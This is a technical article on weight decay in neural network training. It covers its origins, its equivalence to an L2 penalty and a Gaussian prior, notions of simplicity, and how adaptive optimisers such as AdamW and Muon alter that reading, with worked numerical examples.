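# Weight decay as a Gaussian prior, and whether it makes neural networks simpler

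## What weight decay is and what it is said to do

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks. At every training step, it multiplies each of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, by a factor slightly below one. A weight therefore shrinks toward zero unless the training data keep pushing it away. Engineers have used the technique since the 1980s, mostly because networks trained with it often do better on new data. The usual explanation, based on probability and the shape of the training loss, is that weight decay favors simple solutions.

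### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of many connected neurons. Each neuron multiplies the activity of every neuron that feeds it by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total to get its own activity. Once the wiring is fixed, the weights determine which function the network computes. We write this function as f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the list of all the weights.

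Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used a small network to learn facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 members in total. The network took in a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", and had to pick out the right person or people. The trees contain 104 such facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and held out the other four.

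The training loss L(w) measures how badly the network does on the examples it trains on. For each example one takes the gap between the network's output and the right answer, squares it (other measures exist), and averages over all N examples. Training looks for weights that make L small. The standard way to do this is gradient descent: work out the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then move every weight a little way downhill. With ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move, one step is

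w ← w − η∇L

Back-propagation computes the slopes. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) traces the algorithm to the 1960s and 1970s, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that networks trained with it develop useful internal features. Suppose a model has a single weight w, its loss is L(w) = (w − 3)², and training starts at w = 1. The slope there is 2(1 − 3) = −4, so with η = 0.1 one step moves the weight to 1.4 and lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56.

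A low training loss does not guarantee good answers on new inputs. Hinton's network, trained twice from different random starting weights, got all four held-back facts right in one run and three in the other. Other networks overfit, meaning that they fit their training data perfectly but do much worse than this on new data. Deep networks have a lot of room to overfit, since they can fit even randomly assigned labels. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) cites this known result as one reason why deep networks' success on new data is surprising.

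Hanson and Pratt illustrated the problem in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation* (1988) with points from two categories, placed on a plane so that three straight lines would separate them. A network that started with 16 hidden neurons (those between input and output) typically used seven lines. It classified the points, but its boundary was more complicated than the data required, and they warned that such arbitrary boundaries may produce odd answers for other points.

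### The decay step and the L2 penalty

Weight decay changes the gradient descent step in one place:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

The number λ is the decay coefficient. In the one-weight example, with λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the factor 1 − ηλ is 0.95, so the first step gives 0.95 + 0.4 = 1.35 instead of 1.4. If the steps continue, the weight settles at w = 2.4, where the shrinkage and the downhill push cancel. The loss there is 0.36, compared with zero at w = 3, so decay makes the weight smaller but the fit worse.

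Under plain gradient descent, this is the same procedure as adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and the slope of (λ/2)w² is λw, so:

∇[L + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …)] = ∇L + λw

w − η(∇L + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

The added term is the L2 penalty. It is proportional to the squared weight norm, where the weight norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Many authors use "weight decay" and "L2 penalty" as synonyms because the multiplication and the added term are equivalent under plain gradient descent. It is clearer to keep the first name for the multiplication and the second for the added term, since they have different effects under optimisers that rescale the gradient before taking the step.

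Where the loss has no slope with respect to a weight, only weight decay changes it, and the weight shrinks exponentially. Hinton reduced every weight by 0.2% after each of 1,500 updates, enough to shrink an unused weight to about 5% of its starting size. In the *Weight Decay* chapter of their textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues present λ as a continuous control on model complexity, with a small λ leaving the weights almost free and a large one holding them close to zero.

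### Where the method came from

Hinton's stated reason for introducing weight decay in 1986 was to make a network's weights easier to interpret, not to improve generalisation, meaning performance on new data. After long training, the decay and the slope of the loss balance each other, so the size of a surviving weight indicates how useful it is in reducing the error. The weights he displayed came from a run of 1,500 passes through the data, although without decay the network reached negligible error in 573. He also pointed out that weight decay is equivalent to penalising the sum of squared weights. Rumelhart and colleagues reported the same 0.2% decay later that year, in a figure caption.

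Two years later, Hanson and Pratt wrote that weight decay was in general use among people working with neural networks, although most of the work on it was unpublished. They compared such penalties with ridge regression, an older statistical method that accepts a little bias in its estimates to reduce their variance. They also recorded David Rumelhart's influential hypothesis that the simplest robust network that accounts for a data set will, on average, generalise best. Hanson and Pratt objected that plain decay shrinks large weights at the same proportional rate as small ones, so it penalises useful weights along with useless ones. Rumelhart had tried a different penalty, w²/(1 + w²), which shrinks small weights and hardly affects large ones.

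Krogh and Hertz made the case that weight decay improves generalisation in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991). They credited Hinton with observing the benefit in 1987 and set out to explain it. For a linear network, they proved that decay removes the parts of the weight vector that the training data leave undetermined, and that a well-chosen λ also reduces the effect of noise in the targets. They then tested decay on NetTalk, the task of turning written English into phonemes, using a network of about 8,400 weights. They trained on 400 to 5,000 words and tested on 1,000 others. With λ = 0.00008, the squared error on the test words fell clearly, and the share of wrong phonemes fell by less. Values of λ from 0.00005 to 0.0001 gave similar results.

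### Valleys and sharpness

Krogh and Hertz used the picture of a valley to explain what decay does with the undetermined weights. Suppose one output neuron is fed by two hidden neurons, and there is a single training example on which both hidden neurons have activity 1 and the target is 2. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly, such as (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3). Plotted as height above the plane of w₁ and w₂, the loss forms a straight valley whose floor is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The loss is constant along the floor and rises on either side of it.

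The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, makes this exact. With two weights it has four entries, all equal to 1 in this example. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the landscape, and each eigenvalue h_i is the curvature in the corresponding direction. Here the curvature is 2 across the valley and 0 along it. From the floor, a step of length d in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by ½hd². The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is 2 here. If both hidden neurons had activity 10 instead of 1, the sharpness would be 200 and the valley would be much narrower.

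Large networks have such valleys too. With N training examples, one output and W weights, where W is larger than N, the points of zero loss generally form a surface with at least W − N dimensions. Krogh and Hertz called this surface a rain gutter, and noted that in a non-linear network it is probably curved and there may be several unconnected ones. Slight weight decay barely changes the fit, but it makes the weights drift along the valley floor to the point closest to zero. In the two-weight example that point is (1, 1), where the squared weights sum to 2, compared with 4 at (2, 0).

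Krogh and Hertz admitted that for non-linear networks nobody can prove in general that this point is the best choice. They defended it on philosophical grounds, as the solution of smallest complexity "in a loose sense" and the one Ockham would probably have picked.

### What "simple" can mean

The loose meaning of "simpler" matters because researchers measure a network's simplicity in several ways, and these measures can rank the same two networks differently.

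One measure of a network's simplicity is how many active neurons it has. Hanson and Pratt deleted hidden neurons one at a time from a trained network and counted the ones it needed. On a small spoken-digit task, a penalty on whole neurons reduced the average count from 17 to 12, and accuracy on new recordings rose. By this measure, (2, 0) is simpler than (1, 1) because one of its two neurons is idle.

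Another measure is the rank of the matrix of weights between two layers, which is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. A layer with a low-rank matrix passes information on through few independent channels. Rank does not distinguish the candidates in the two-weight example, because each candidate's matrix has only one row and therefore rank 1.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write the network down, and it depends on the code. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) uses a code suited to weights drawn from a bell curve with a fixed width, centred on zero. The length is then proportional to the sum of the squared weights, as is the L2 penalty. Under this code, the weights (1, 1) have a shorter description than (2, 0). A code with a very short symbol for "no connection"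 could make (2, 0) shorter.

Weight decay is also said to make a network's output smoother. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, argue that large weights tend to cause sharp transitions in a neuron's response, so that a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. If the activities of the two hidden neurons shift by a total distance of 0.1, the output of the (1, 1) network changes by at most 0.14 and that of the (2, 0) network by up to 0.2, so the (1, 1) network is smoother.

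Hinton had already run into this disagreement in 1986. He found that decay sometimes made two neurons develop nearly the same weights, each half as large as a single neuron would need. This split lowers the weight norm because (½w)² + (½w)² is half of w², even though it uses more neurons.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to choose simple functions among those that fit the data, but the phrase has other uses. Belrose and colleagues study a bias in the order of learning. In their experiments, image classifiers first relied on crude statistics of each class, such as average pixel values and the correlations between pixels, and picked up finer structure later. For a stretch early in training, the networks would assign an image to a different class if its crude statistics were edited to match that class. Belrose and colleagues distinguish this from a bias in the architecture, whereby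 most random settings of the weights that fit the training data also do well on new data, and from a tendency to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. All of these biases could be present without weight decay, so a claim that weight decay makes networks simpler has to mean that it adds to whatever bias the architecture and gradient descent already supply.

### The three claims

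Weight decay is usually said to amount to a Gaussian prior. Before seeing any data, we assume that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², so a large weight is improbable unless the data support it. This interpretation is nearly as old as weight decay itself. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, interpreted their own complexity penalty as an assumption about the prior distribution of the weights.

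Weight decay is also said to suppress the sharp directions of the loss. Some people mean that the penalty shrinks the part of the weight vector that lies along directions of high curvature. Others mean that training with decay ends at a flatter point, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is smaller than it would be without decay.

The conclusion is that weight decay leads to simpler solutions. Schmidhuber links flatness to simplicity with an argument about precision, which he summarises from work he did with Sepp Hochreiter in the 1990s. In a wide flat region of weight space, the loss stays about the same when the weights change a little, so the weights can be written down roughly, in few bits. A network in such a region has a short description, and on this argument it should overfit less. "Simple" here means short to describe, and a further argument is needed to show that such a network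 has fewer neurons, lower rank or a smoother function.

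## How an L2 penalty becomes a Gaussian prior

Training with an L2 penalty is the same optimisation problem as assuming a Gaussian prior and finding the most probable weights given the data. Nowlan and Hinton credit this observation to R. Szeliski (personal communication, 1985) in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*. The derivation is short, but its constants are easy to get wrong, and they determine how strong an assumption about the weights a given λ implies.

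### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

Write D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the right answers in the data. The prior is p(w), and p(D) is a constant that does not depend on the weights. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the product into a sum:

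−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w) + log p(D)

The MAP estimate, the weight setting with the highest posterior density, is therefore the one that makes the right-hand side smallest.

If the examples are independent once the weights are fixed, their probabilities multiply and the negative logarithms add up. The usual loss for a classifier, the cross-entropy, is minus the log of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so its sum over the data is exactly the negative log-likelihood, −log p(D | w). This sum equals N·L(w), because L(w) is the average over N examples. Squared error also corresponds to a negative log-likelihood if each target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance s². Each example then contributes (y − f_w(x))²/(2s²) plus a constant.

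Under the prior, a single weight has the density

p(w_i) = (1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−w_i²/(2σ²))

We assume that the weights are independent and share one variance, which *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) calls an isotropic prior. For W weights, the negative logarithm is then

−log p(w) = (1/(2σ²)) (w₁² + w₂² + …) + (W/2) log(2πσ²)

The last term does not depend on the weights, so we can drop it along with log p(D). The MAP estimate minimises

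N·L(w) + (1/(2σ²)) (w₁² + w₂² + …)

Dividing by N does not move the minimum, and it gives the averaged loss plus a penalty:

L(w) + (1/(2Nσ²)) (w₁² + w₂² + …)

This matches the L2 penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …) if λ = 1/(Nσ²), or equivalently

σ² = 1/(λN)

The same steps work for other priors. A uniform prior adds no penalty, so in linear regression it gives ordinary least squares, as *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) shows. Conversely, a penalty R(w) added to the averaged loss corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−N·R(w)), as long as that expression has a finite integral. Because this holds for any such penalty, the correspondence gives no reason to believe the prior. Nowlan and Hinton wrote that a good theoretical justification of the Gaussian is hard to find for multilayer networks, and pointed instead to Hinton's evidence from 1987 that it greatly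 improves generalisation.

### How tight the implied prior is

If λ = 0.0005 and N = 50,000, then λN = 25, σ² = 0.04 and σ = 0.2, so the prior puts about 95% of the weights between −0.4 and 0.4. With ten times as much data and the same λ, λN is 250 and σ falls to about 0.063. A weight of 0.4 is then more than six standard deviations from zero instead of two. Keeping the prior at σ = 0.2 would require cutting λ to 0.00005.

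Keeping λ fixed as the dataset grows differs from standard Bayesian inference, where the prior stays the same and its influence fades as data accumulate. In the earlier example with L(w) = (w − 3)² and λ = 0.5, the weight settles at 2.4. If this loss is the negative log-likelihood of one data point, the implied prior variance is 2. Suppose nine more data points arrive and the average loss keeps the same form. If λ stays at 0.5, the weight stays at 2.4 and the implied variance shrinks to 0.2. If the variance stays at 2 instead, λ drops to 0.05 and the weight moves to 2.93, close to the value of 3 that fits the data best.

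For squared error, σ² also depends on the noise variance s². If L is the plain average of squared errors, σ² = 2s²/(λN). For summed errors, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the penalty's coefficient as the variance of the measurements divided by the variance of the prior. The penalty therefore counts for more when the measurements are noisy or the prior is narrow. Hinton and van Camp concluded that only this ratio matters, and that trying several values on held-out data is usually better than guessing it.

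Published statements of the correspondence often lose a constant. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trains networks to classify jets of particles and introduces weight decay with the update

θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ)

where θ is the list of weights. The paper equates this with maximising the posterior under a prior proportional to exp(−λ‖θ‖²), in which ‖θ‖² is the sum of squared weights, and adds that the penalty suppresses sharp directions of the loss. But λθ is the slope of (λ/2)‖θ‖². For a loss summed over the examples, the update therefore implies exp(−(λ/2)‖θ‖²), with variance 1/λ, twice the variance of the prior Glowacki wrote down. The printed prior belongs with a penalty of λ‖θ‖². Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, pairs the two correctly and states the condition, which is that the loss must be the full negative log-likelihood.

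A factor of two is small beside a missing factor of N. Glowacki used 200,000 training jets and λ = 0.0005. The printed prior would then have σ ≈ 32 and the corrected one for a summed loss σ ≈ 45, and both are so wide that they hardly constrain the weights. If the loss is an average, as it usually is in practice, σ is 0.1. (These figures assume plain gradient descent. Glowacki used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient.)

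Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) use both versions in one appendix of *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*. In one experiment, they take the prior variance to be 1/λ for a loss averaged over N examples, and conclude that a λ of about 6 to 8 would match their prior. In another, they use the correct formula, λ = 1/(Nσ²). With that formula and their 200 training points, the matching λ in the first experiment is about 0.03 to 0.04.

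Different weights can have different prior variances. In the second of those experiments, the prior variances of the three layers were 0.25, 0.33 and 0.40, which correspond to λ = 0.02, 0.015 and 0.0125. Nowlan and Hinton report that David MacKay, who also developed a way of choosing λ by Bayesian evidence, got better generalisation with separate values of λ for different layers than with a single value.

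### The penalty as the length of a message

Hinton and van Camp reached the same objective by minimizing the length of a message, without treating the prior as a belief. They imagine a sender who has the inputs and the correct answers, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its error on every example, which lets the receiver reconstruct the answers exactly. With a complicated network, the weights take more bits to send and the errors take fewer, and the best network is the one with the shortest total message.

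If the two sides agree on a probability distribution beforehand, an item with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to send. A weight rounded to steps of a small width t has a probability of about t times its density. With a Gaussian distribution for the weights, the cost of sending w is therefore

log₂(σ√(2π)/t) + w²/(2σ² ln 2) bits

With σ = 0.2 and t = 0.001, a weight of 0 takes about 9 bits to encode, a weight of 0.4 about 12 and a weight of 1 about 27. The first term is the same for every weight, so only the second can change during training. Coding the errors with a Gaussian in the same way gives a squared-error term, and the total code length is again the MAP objective.

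This code uses 9 bits even for a weight of zero, so a connection that decay has made useless still takes almost as many bits as a working one. Hinton and van Camp objected more strongly to the fixed rounding, which they called "a terrible waste of bits". Many weights can be quite inaccurate without harming the network's predictions, so they don't need to be sent precisely.

Their remedy was to replace each weight by a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one precise value from this distribution, and sends that value using the prior code. Once the receiver has all the right answers, it can run the same learning algorithm, recover the same posterior, and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have also reached the receiver, so they come off the bill. The net cost, in units of log₂ e bits, is

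log(σ/τ) + (τ² + μ² − σ²)/(2σ²)

With σ = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, a weight that must be accurate to τ = 0.01 takes about 6.5 bits to encode, and one that needs to be accurate only to τ = 0.1 takes about 3.3. If the data do not constrain a weight at all, its posterior equals the prior and it takes zero bits.

An L2 penalty keeps only the μ² term, so it does not reward tolerance to rounding, the property Schmidhuber's argument for flat regions depends on. The description-length reading of weight decay therefore gives no reason, by itself, to prefer flat solutions.

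### What other priors treat as likely

Under a Gaussian prior, most weights are moderate, very large ones are almost impossible, and the density at zero is barely higher than at other small values. The Laplace prior has density (1/(2b)) exp(−|w|/b), with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. Its negative logarithm is |w|/b plus a constant, which gives the L1 penalty, α times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the loss is averaged over N examples, b = 1/(αN). When both priors have the same standard deviation, the probability that a weight is more than five standard deviations from zero is about 1 in 1,200 under the Laplace prior and 1 in 1.7 million under the Gaussian.

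The two penalties also shrink weights differently. The L2 penalty pulls a weight toward zero with strength λw, which weakens as the weight approaches zero, while the L1 penalty pulls with the same strength α at any size. With both coefficients at 0.5, a weight whose loss is (w − 3)² settles at 2.4 under L2 and 2.75 under L1. If the loss is (w − 0.1)², it settles at 0.08 under L2 and at exactly 0 under L1.

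In the valley example, a Gaussian prior gives the weights (1, 1) a higher density than (2, 0), just as the L2 penalty is smaller at (1, 1). A Laplace prior gives both the same density, since the absolute weights sum to 2 in each case.

Nowlan and Hinton wanted a prior that would remove small weights without shrinking the large ones the data require. They first mixed two Gaussians centred on zero, one narrow and one broad. The narrow Gaussian pulls small weights strongly toward zero, while large weights fall under the broad one and are pulled only weakly. If the mixture is half-and-half, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, the density of the weight vector (2, 0) is about 16 times that of (1, 1). When the broad Gaussian becomes flat, the resulting penalty closely resembles the weight-elimination penalty of Weigend and colleagues.

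Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, used a mixture of several Gaussians as the prior and let their means, widths and proportions adapt during training. Under this prior, a set of weights counts as simple if it forms tight clusters. The penalty pulls a weight near a cluster toward that cluster's centre, which need not be zero.

They tested the idea on a network with 101 weights that had to decide whether a pattern of ten bits had shifted one place to the left or to the right. They ran each method ten times, with only 100 training cases. Ordinary training got 67.3% of the test cases right, and stopping early using validation data got 83.5%. Weight elimination got 89.8%, and a mixture of ten adaptive Gaussians got 97.1%. The comparison did not include plain weight decay. The trained weights had no significant cluster at zero, so the usual assumption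 that a network contains many unnecessary weights was wrong for this task. The appropriate prior was different for a second task, predicting yearly sunspot numbers, where the weights ended up close to a mixture of one narrow and one broad Gaussian, both centred on zero.

### A single point, in one set of coordinates

Bayesian inference produces a distribution over weights, and predictions should average over it, but training with an L2 penalty returns only the distribution's peak. This loses little for linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, because the posterior is Gaussian and its peak is also its mean, but a neural network's posterior can have many peaks.

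Suppose the posterior density of a weight is 10 between 0 and 0.01, and 0.9 between 1 and 2. The MAP estimate lies in the first interval, which holds 10% of the probability. The Gaussian prior over the weights of a large network is a more extreme case. Its density is highest where every weight is zero, but almost all of its probability lies far from there.

Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, describe weight decay as equivalent to MAP estimation with independent Gaussian priors, and count the lack of uncertainty in such point estimates as a limitation of standard networks. Herbrich and colleagues measured how much this can hurt predictions outside the range of the training data. They trained a network with 83 weights on 200 points from a curve and scored those predictions by average negative log-likelihood, where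 lower is better and −0.69 was the best possible. Over 20 curves, the median score was 12.09 for Adam without weight decay, 4.05 for the best of five settings of AdamW (a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient), and 0.80 for their own method, which keeps a distribution for every weight.

A standard fix did about as well. It puts a Gaussian around the MAP estimate, with a width set by the curvature of the log posterior there. Its median was 0.77, against 0.82 for their method. This suggests that much of AdamW's deficit came from having no spread, although the fixed MAP estimate also used a penalty set layer by layer from the assumed prior. In a further test, where the data came from a larger network than the one being trained, AdamW scored −0.36 and beat their method's 0.01, but its λ was chosen to give the best score on that same test.

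The peak also moves when we describe the same weights in different coordinates. In the one-weight example with one training point, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 2.4 and variance 0.4. Describe the model by v = e^w instead. Each w corresponds to exactly one v, and the probability of any range of values stays the same. Density, however, is probability per unit of length, and equal steps in w cover more and more length in v as w grows. The density of v is the density of w divided by e^w, so its logarithm is, up to a constant,

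−(w − 2.4)²/0.8 − w

This is largest at w = 2.0, so the MAP estimate has moved from 2.4 to 2.0 without any change in the data or the assumptions. The mean of v corresponds to w = 2.6, while the median stays at 2.4. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) notes that, in general, the mean and the mode both depend on the coordinates, and the median does not extend easily to several dimensions. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) reports the criticism that this dependence on coordinates makes MAP estimation not properly Bayesian, and defines a version that gives the same answer in all coordinates.

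Changing coordinates can reverse MAP estimation's preference for small weights. In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) start with a Gaussian prior exp(−θ²/2) on a weight θ and switch to the coordinate 1/θ. Written in terms of θ, the prior density that MAP estimation now uses is proportional to θ² exp(−θ²/2), which is zero at θ = 0 and highest at about ±1.41. They also fitted a sum of bump-shaped functions to noisy data in both coordinates. In the inverted coordinates, the MAP estimate used more of the functions and gave a less smooth curve, even though the probabilistic model was the same. They showed that for any value θ₀, the coordinate (θ − θ₀)³ makes θ₀ the MAP estimate whatever the data.

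Qiu and colleagues then looked for the most probable function instead of the most probable weights, which removes the dependence on coordinates. For neural networks, this objective has degenerate solutions with infinite density, and computing it directly can take orders of magnitude more computation and memory. They therefore built an approximation that is practical for large networks, and ordinary MAP estimation often matched its accuracy. They doubt that the dependence on coordinates does much harm in practice, because nobody changes coordinates during training and researchers have developed architectures and training methods around the standard ones.

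## Where the Gaussian reading fails: adaptive optimisers and normalisation layers

Weight decay matches a Gaussian prior only if the optimiser is plain gradient descent and the size of the weights affects what the network computes. Engineers train most large networks with optimisers that rescale the gradient, so the first condition fails. Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that these networks usually use decoupled weight decay, which breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation. Normalisation layers, also standard in these networks, make the output independent of the size of some weights.

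### Two ways to add decay to Adam

Adam gives each weight its own step size. For every weight it keeps m, a running average of recent gradients, and v, a running average of recent squared gradients. It then moves the weight by −ηm/√v, with a tiny constant added to √v to prevent division by zero. Since √v is roughly the typical size of the gradient, a weight with small gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

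An L2 penalty enters Adam through the gradient g, so its slope λw goes into both averages:

g = ∇L + λw

w ← w − ηm/√v

Decoupled weight decay keeps the penalty out of the averages and shrinks the weight separately:

g = ∇L

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/√v

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed this second version, AdamW, in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. Their λ is the whole shrinkage per step, which is ηλ in our notation.

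Training comes to rest where the steps average out to zero. With the L2 penalty, that happens where ∇L + λw = 0. This is the same condition as under gradient descent, so the MAP estimate is still a resting point. With AdamW, the condition is

λw = −m/√v

If the gradients are noise-free and steady, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so the right-hand side is 1 or −1. The weight therefore stops at 1/λ or −1/λ, unless it first reaches a point where the gradient is zero. There the gradient keeps changing sign, and the resulting small updates balance the decay.

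For the earlier loss (w − 3)² with λ = 0.5, Adam with the penalty settles at 2.4 and AdamW settles at 2. With λ = 0.25, the penalty gives 2.67, but AdamW's limit is now 4, so the weight reaches 3 and decay does not shrink it. In the earlier example, ten times as much data moved the MAP estimate to 2.93, but AdamW with λ = 0.5 still settles at 2 because dividing by √v cancels the larger gradient of the summed loss.

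Loshchilov and Hutter proved that an L2 penalty can reproduce decoupled decay only if the optimiser rescales every weight's gradient by the same amount. Suppose two weights have typical gradients of 0.01 and 1. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by these numbers, as it does the loss gradient, so the L2 penalty shrinks the first weight 100 times faster, relative to its size, than the second. Decoupled decay shrinks both at the same relative rate.

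They also found a case where decoupled decay is still a penalty. If the optimiser divides the gradient of weight i by a fixed number s_i, decoupled decay takes exactly the same steps as that optimiser would take without decay on the loss

L(w) + (λ/2)(s₁w₁² + s₂w₂² + …)

The slope of the penalty for weight i is λs_iw_i, which the optimiser divides by s_i, leaving λw_i. In Bayesian terms, the penalty gives each weight its own Gaussian prior, with variance 1/(λNs_i). In Adam, s_i corresponds to √v, so a weight with typical gradient 1 gets a prior variance 100 times smaller than a weight with typical gradient 0.01. A real prior could not depend on the gradients, because the gradients depend on the data. Adam also changes s_i at every step, so Loshchilov and Hutter offer this result only as an intuition for AdamW.

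Loshchilov and Hutter trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with many combinations of learning rate and decay. Adding an L2 penalty did not improve Adam's best results. AdamW cut the test error by about 15% relative to Adam, which made it competitive with gradient descent.

### AdamW and Muon as bounds on the weights

AdamW's resting points look like the solution to a problem with a hard limit on each weight, and Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that this is right under certain conditions. If AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem

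minimise L(w), with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ

At a KKT point, for each weight, either the loss has zero slope or the weight is at its limit and following the slope downhill would take it past that limit. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips, no other point within the limits has a lower loss.

The proof starts from a simplified AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient. Its step can be written as

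w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ(−sign(∇L)/λ)

The last bracket is a corner of the box in which every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. Each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way toward the corner that lowers the loss fastest, so weights inside the box cannot leave it. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a function within a convex region. The matching prior is uniform over the box, so a weight is as likely to be 0.9/λ as 0.

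The theorem assumes that every step uses the full training set and that β₁ ≤ β₂, where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages m and v forget old gradients. Xie and Li gave a counterexample with β₁ > β₂ in which AdamW converges outside the box. They also trained a small two-layer transformer on a standard text dataset with λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight settled below 1/λ when β₁ = β₂ and when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, but it went past 1/λ with the default values of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. They attribute this to ηλ being larger than 1 − β₂ = 0.001 in those runs.

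Language model training uses much smaller values. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, describe λ = 0.1 as a kind of default. With η = 0.0003, ηλ is only 0.00003, so the bound should roughly hold even with the default averages. But the bound is then 10, while weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs per neuron usually start with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the bound gives little information about where the weights end up.

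Gradient noise is more important here. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient varies from step to step. The average m mostly cancels this noise, but v does not, because squares are never negative. If the average gradient is ḡ and the noise has standard deviation s, the resting condition becomes roughly

λw = −ḡ/√(ḡ² + s²)

Xie and Li therefore think weights are unlikely to reach the bound when the noise is large. In the one-weight example with λ = 0.5, noise with s = 10 moves the resting point from 2 to about 0.8. Batches four times as large would halve the noise and move the resting point to about 1.2. When the noise dominates, the condition is close to ḡ + λsw = 0, which is an L2 penalty with strength λs, as in Loshchilov and Hutter's result for a fixed rescaling. So AdamW acts like a box constraint when gradients have little noise, but when they are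 noisy it acts like a Gaussian prior whose width differs between weights and depends on the batch size.

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, has a matching bound. Instead of rescaling the weights one by one, Muon replaces the gradient matrix by a matrix Q that has similar directions but whose singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along its principal directions, are all 1. The update with decoupled decay is

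W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηQ

Each Muon step adds at most η to a weight matrix's largest singular value, and decay removes a fraction ηλ of that value, so it cannot stay above 1/λ. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves that Muon with decoupled decay converges to KKT points of the loss under this bound. In a related result, Sfyraki and Wang showed that Muon with decay is a Frank–Wolfe method that uses noisy gradients, as summarised in *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026).

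The two bounds allow very different matrices. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with every entry equal to 1/λ satisfies AdamW's bound, but its largest singular value is 1,000/λ, which is 1,000 times the limit Muon's bound sets. The same λ therefore produces a different preference under each optimiser.

### The weights as a moving average

The AdamW update also has the form of an exponential moving average, as Wang and Aitchison (2024) showed in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*:

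w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλq, where q = −(1/λ)m/√v

The current weights are an average of past values of q, with older values counting for less. The average is mostly over the last 1/(ηλ) steps, which is about 33,000 steps when η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. A value from 33,000 steps ago then counts 37% as much as the latest one, and a value from 100,000 steps ago counts 5% as much. The contribution of the random starting weights shrinks at the same rate.

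Wang and Aitchison proposed that the best length for this average, measured in passes through the data, should stay roughly constant as the dataset grows. They tested this by training two kinds of image classifier on subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 80 to about 1,280 images per class. The best λ fell sharply as the dataset grew, while the best averaging length changed much less. They found the same pattern when they trained a language model with 124 million weights on a quarter, a half and all of its training text.

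A Gaussian prior with a fixed variance also requires λ to fall in proportion to 1/N, so this experiment does not distinguish the two readings. Varying the learning rate η does, because η appears in the averaging length but not in the formula λ = 1/(Nσ²). Wang and Aitchison cite earlier runs with small language models in which the final loss depended little on η when ηλ was held fixed, and much more when λ was held fixed. We would expect this if the averaging length matters, but a prior does not explain it.

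### Bayesian filtering

Laurence Aitchison's *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (2018) is the best attempt to keep a probabilistic reading of decoupled decay. The best value of any one weight depends on all the others, which keep changing during training. Aitchison therefore treats the optimiser as tracking a moving target, much as a radar system tracks an aircraft from noisy readings.

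Bayesian filtering does this in two stages. Before each batch, it predicts how the target has drifted. After the batch, it corrects the prediction using the new data. As Loshchilov and Hutter summarise the method, Aitchison assumes that the target drifts according to

new value = (1 − ηλ) × old value + Gaussian noise

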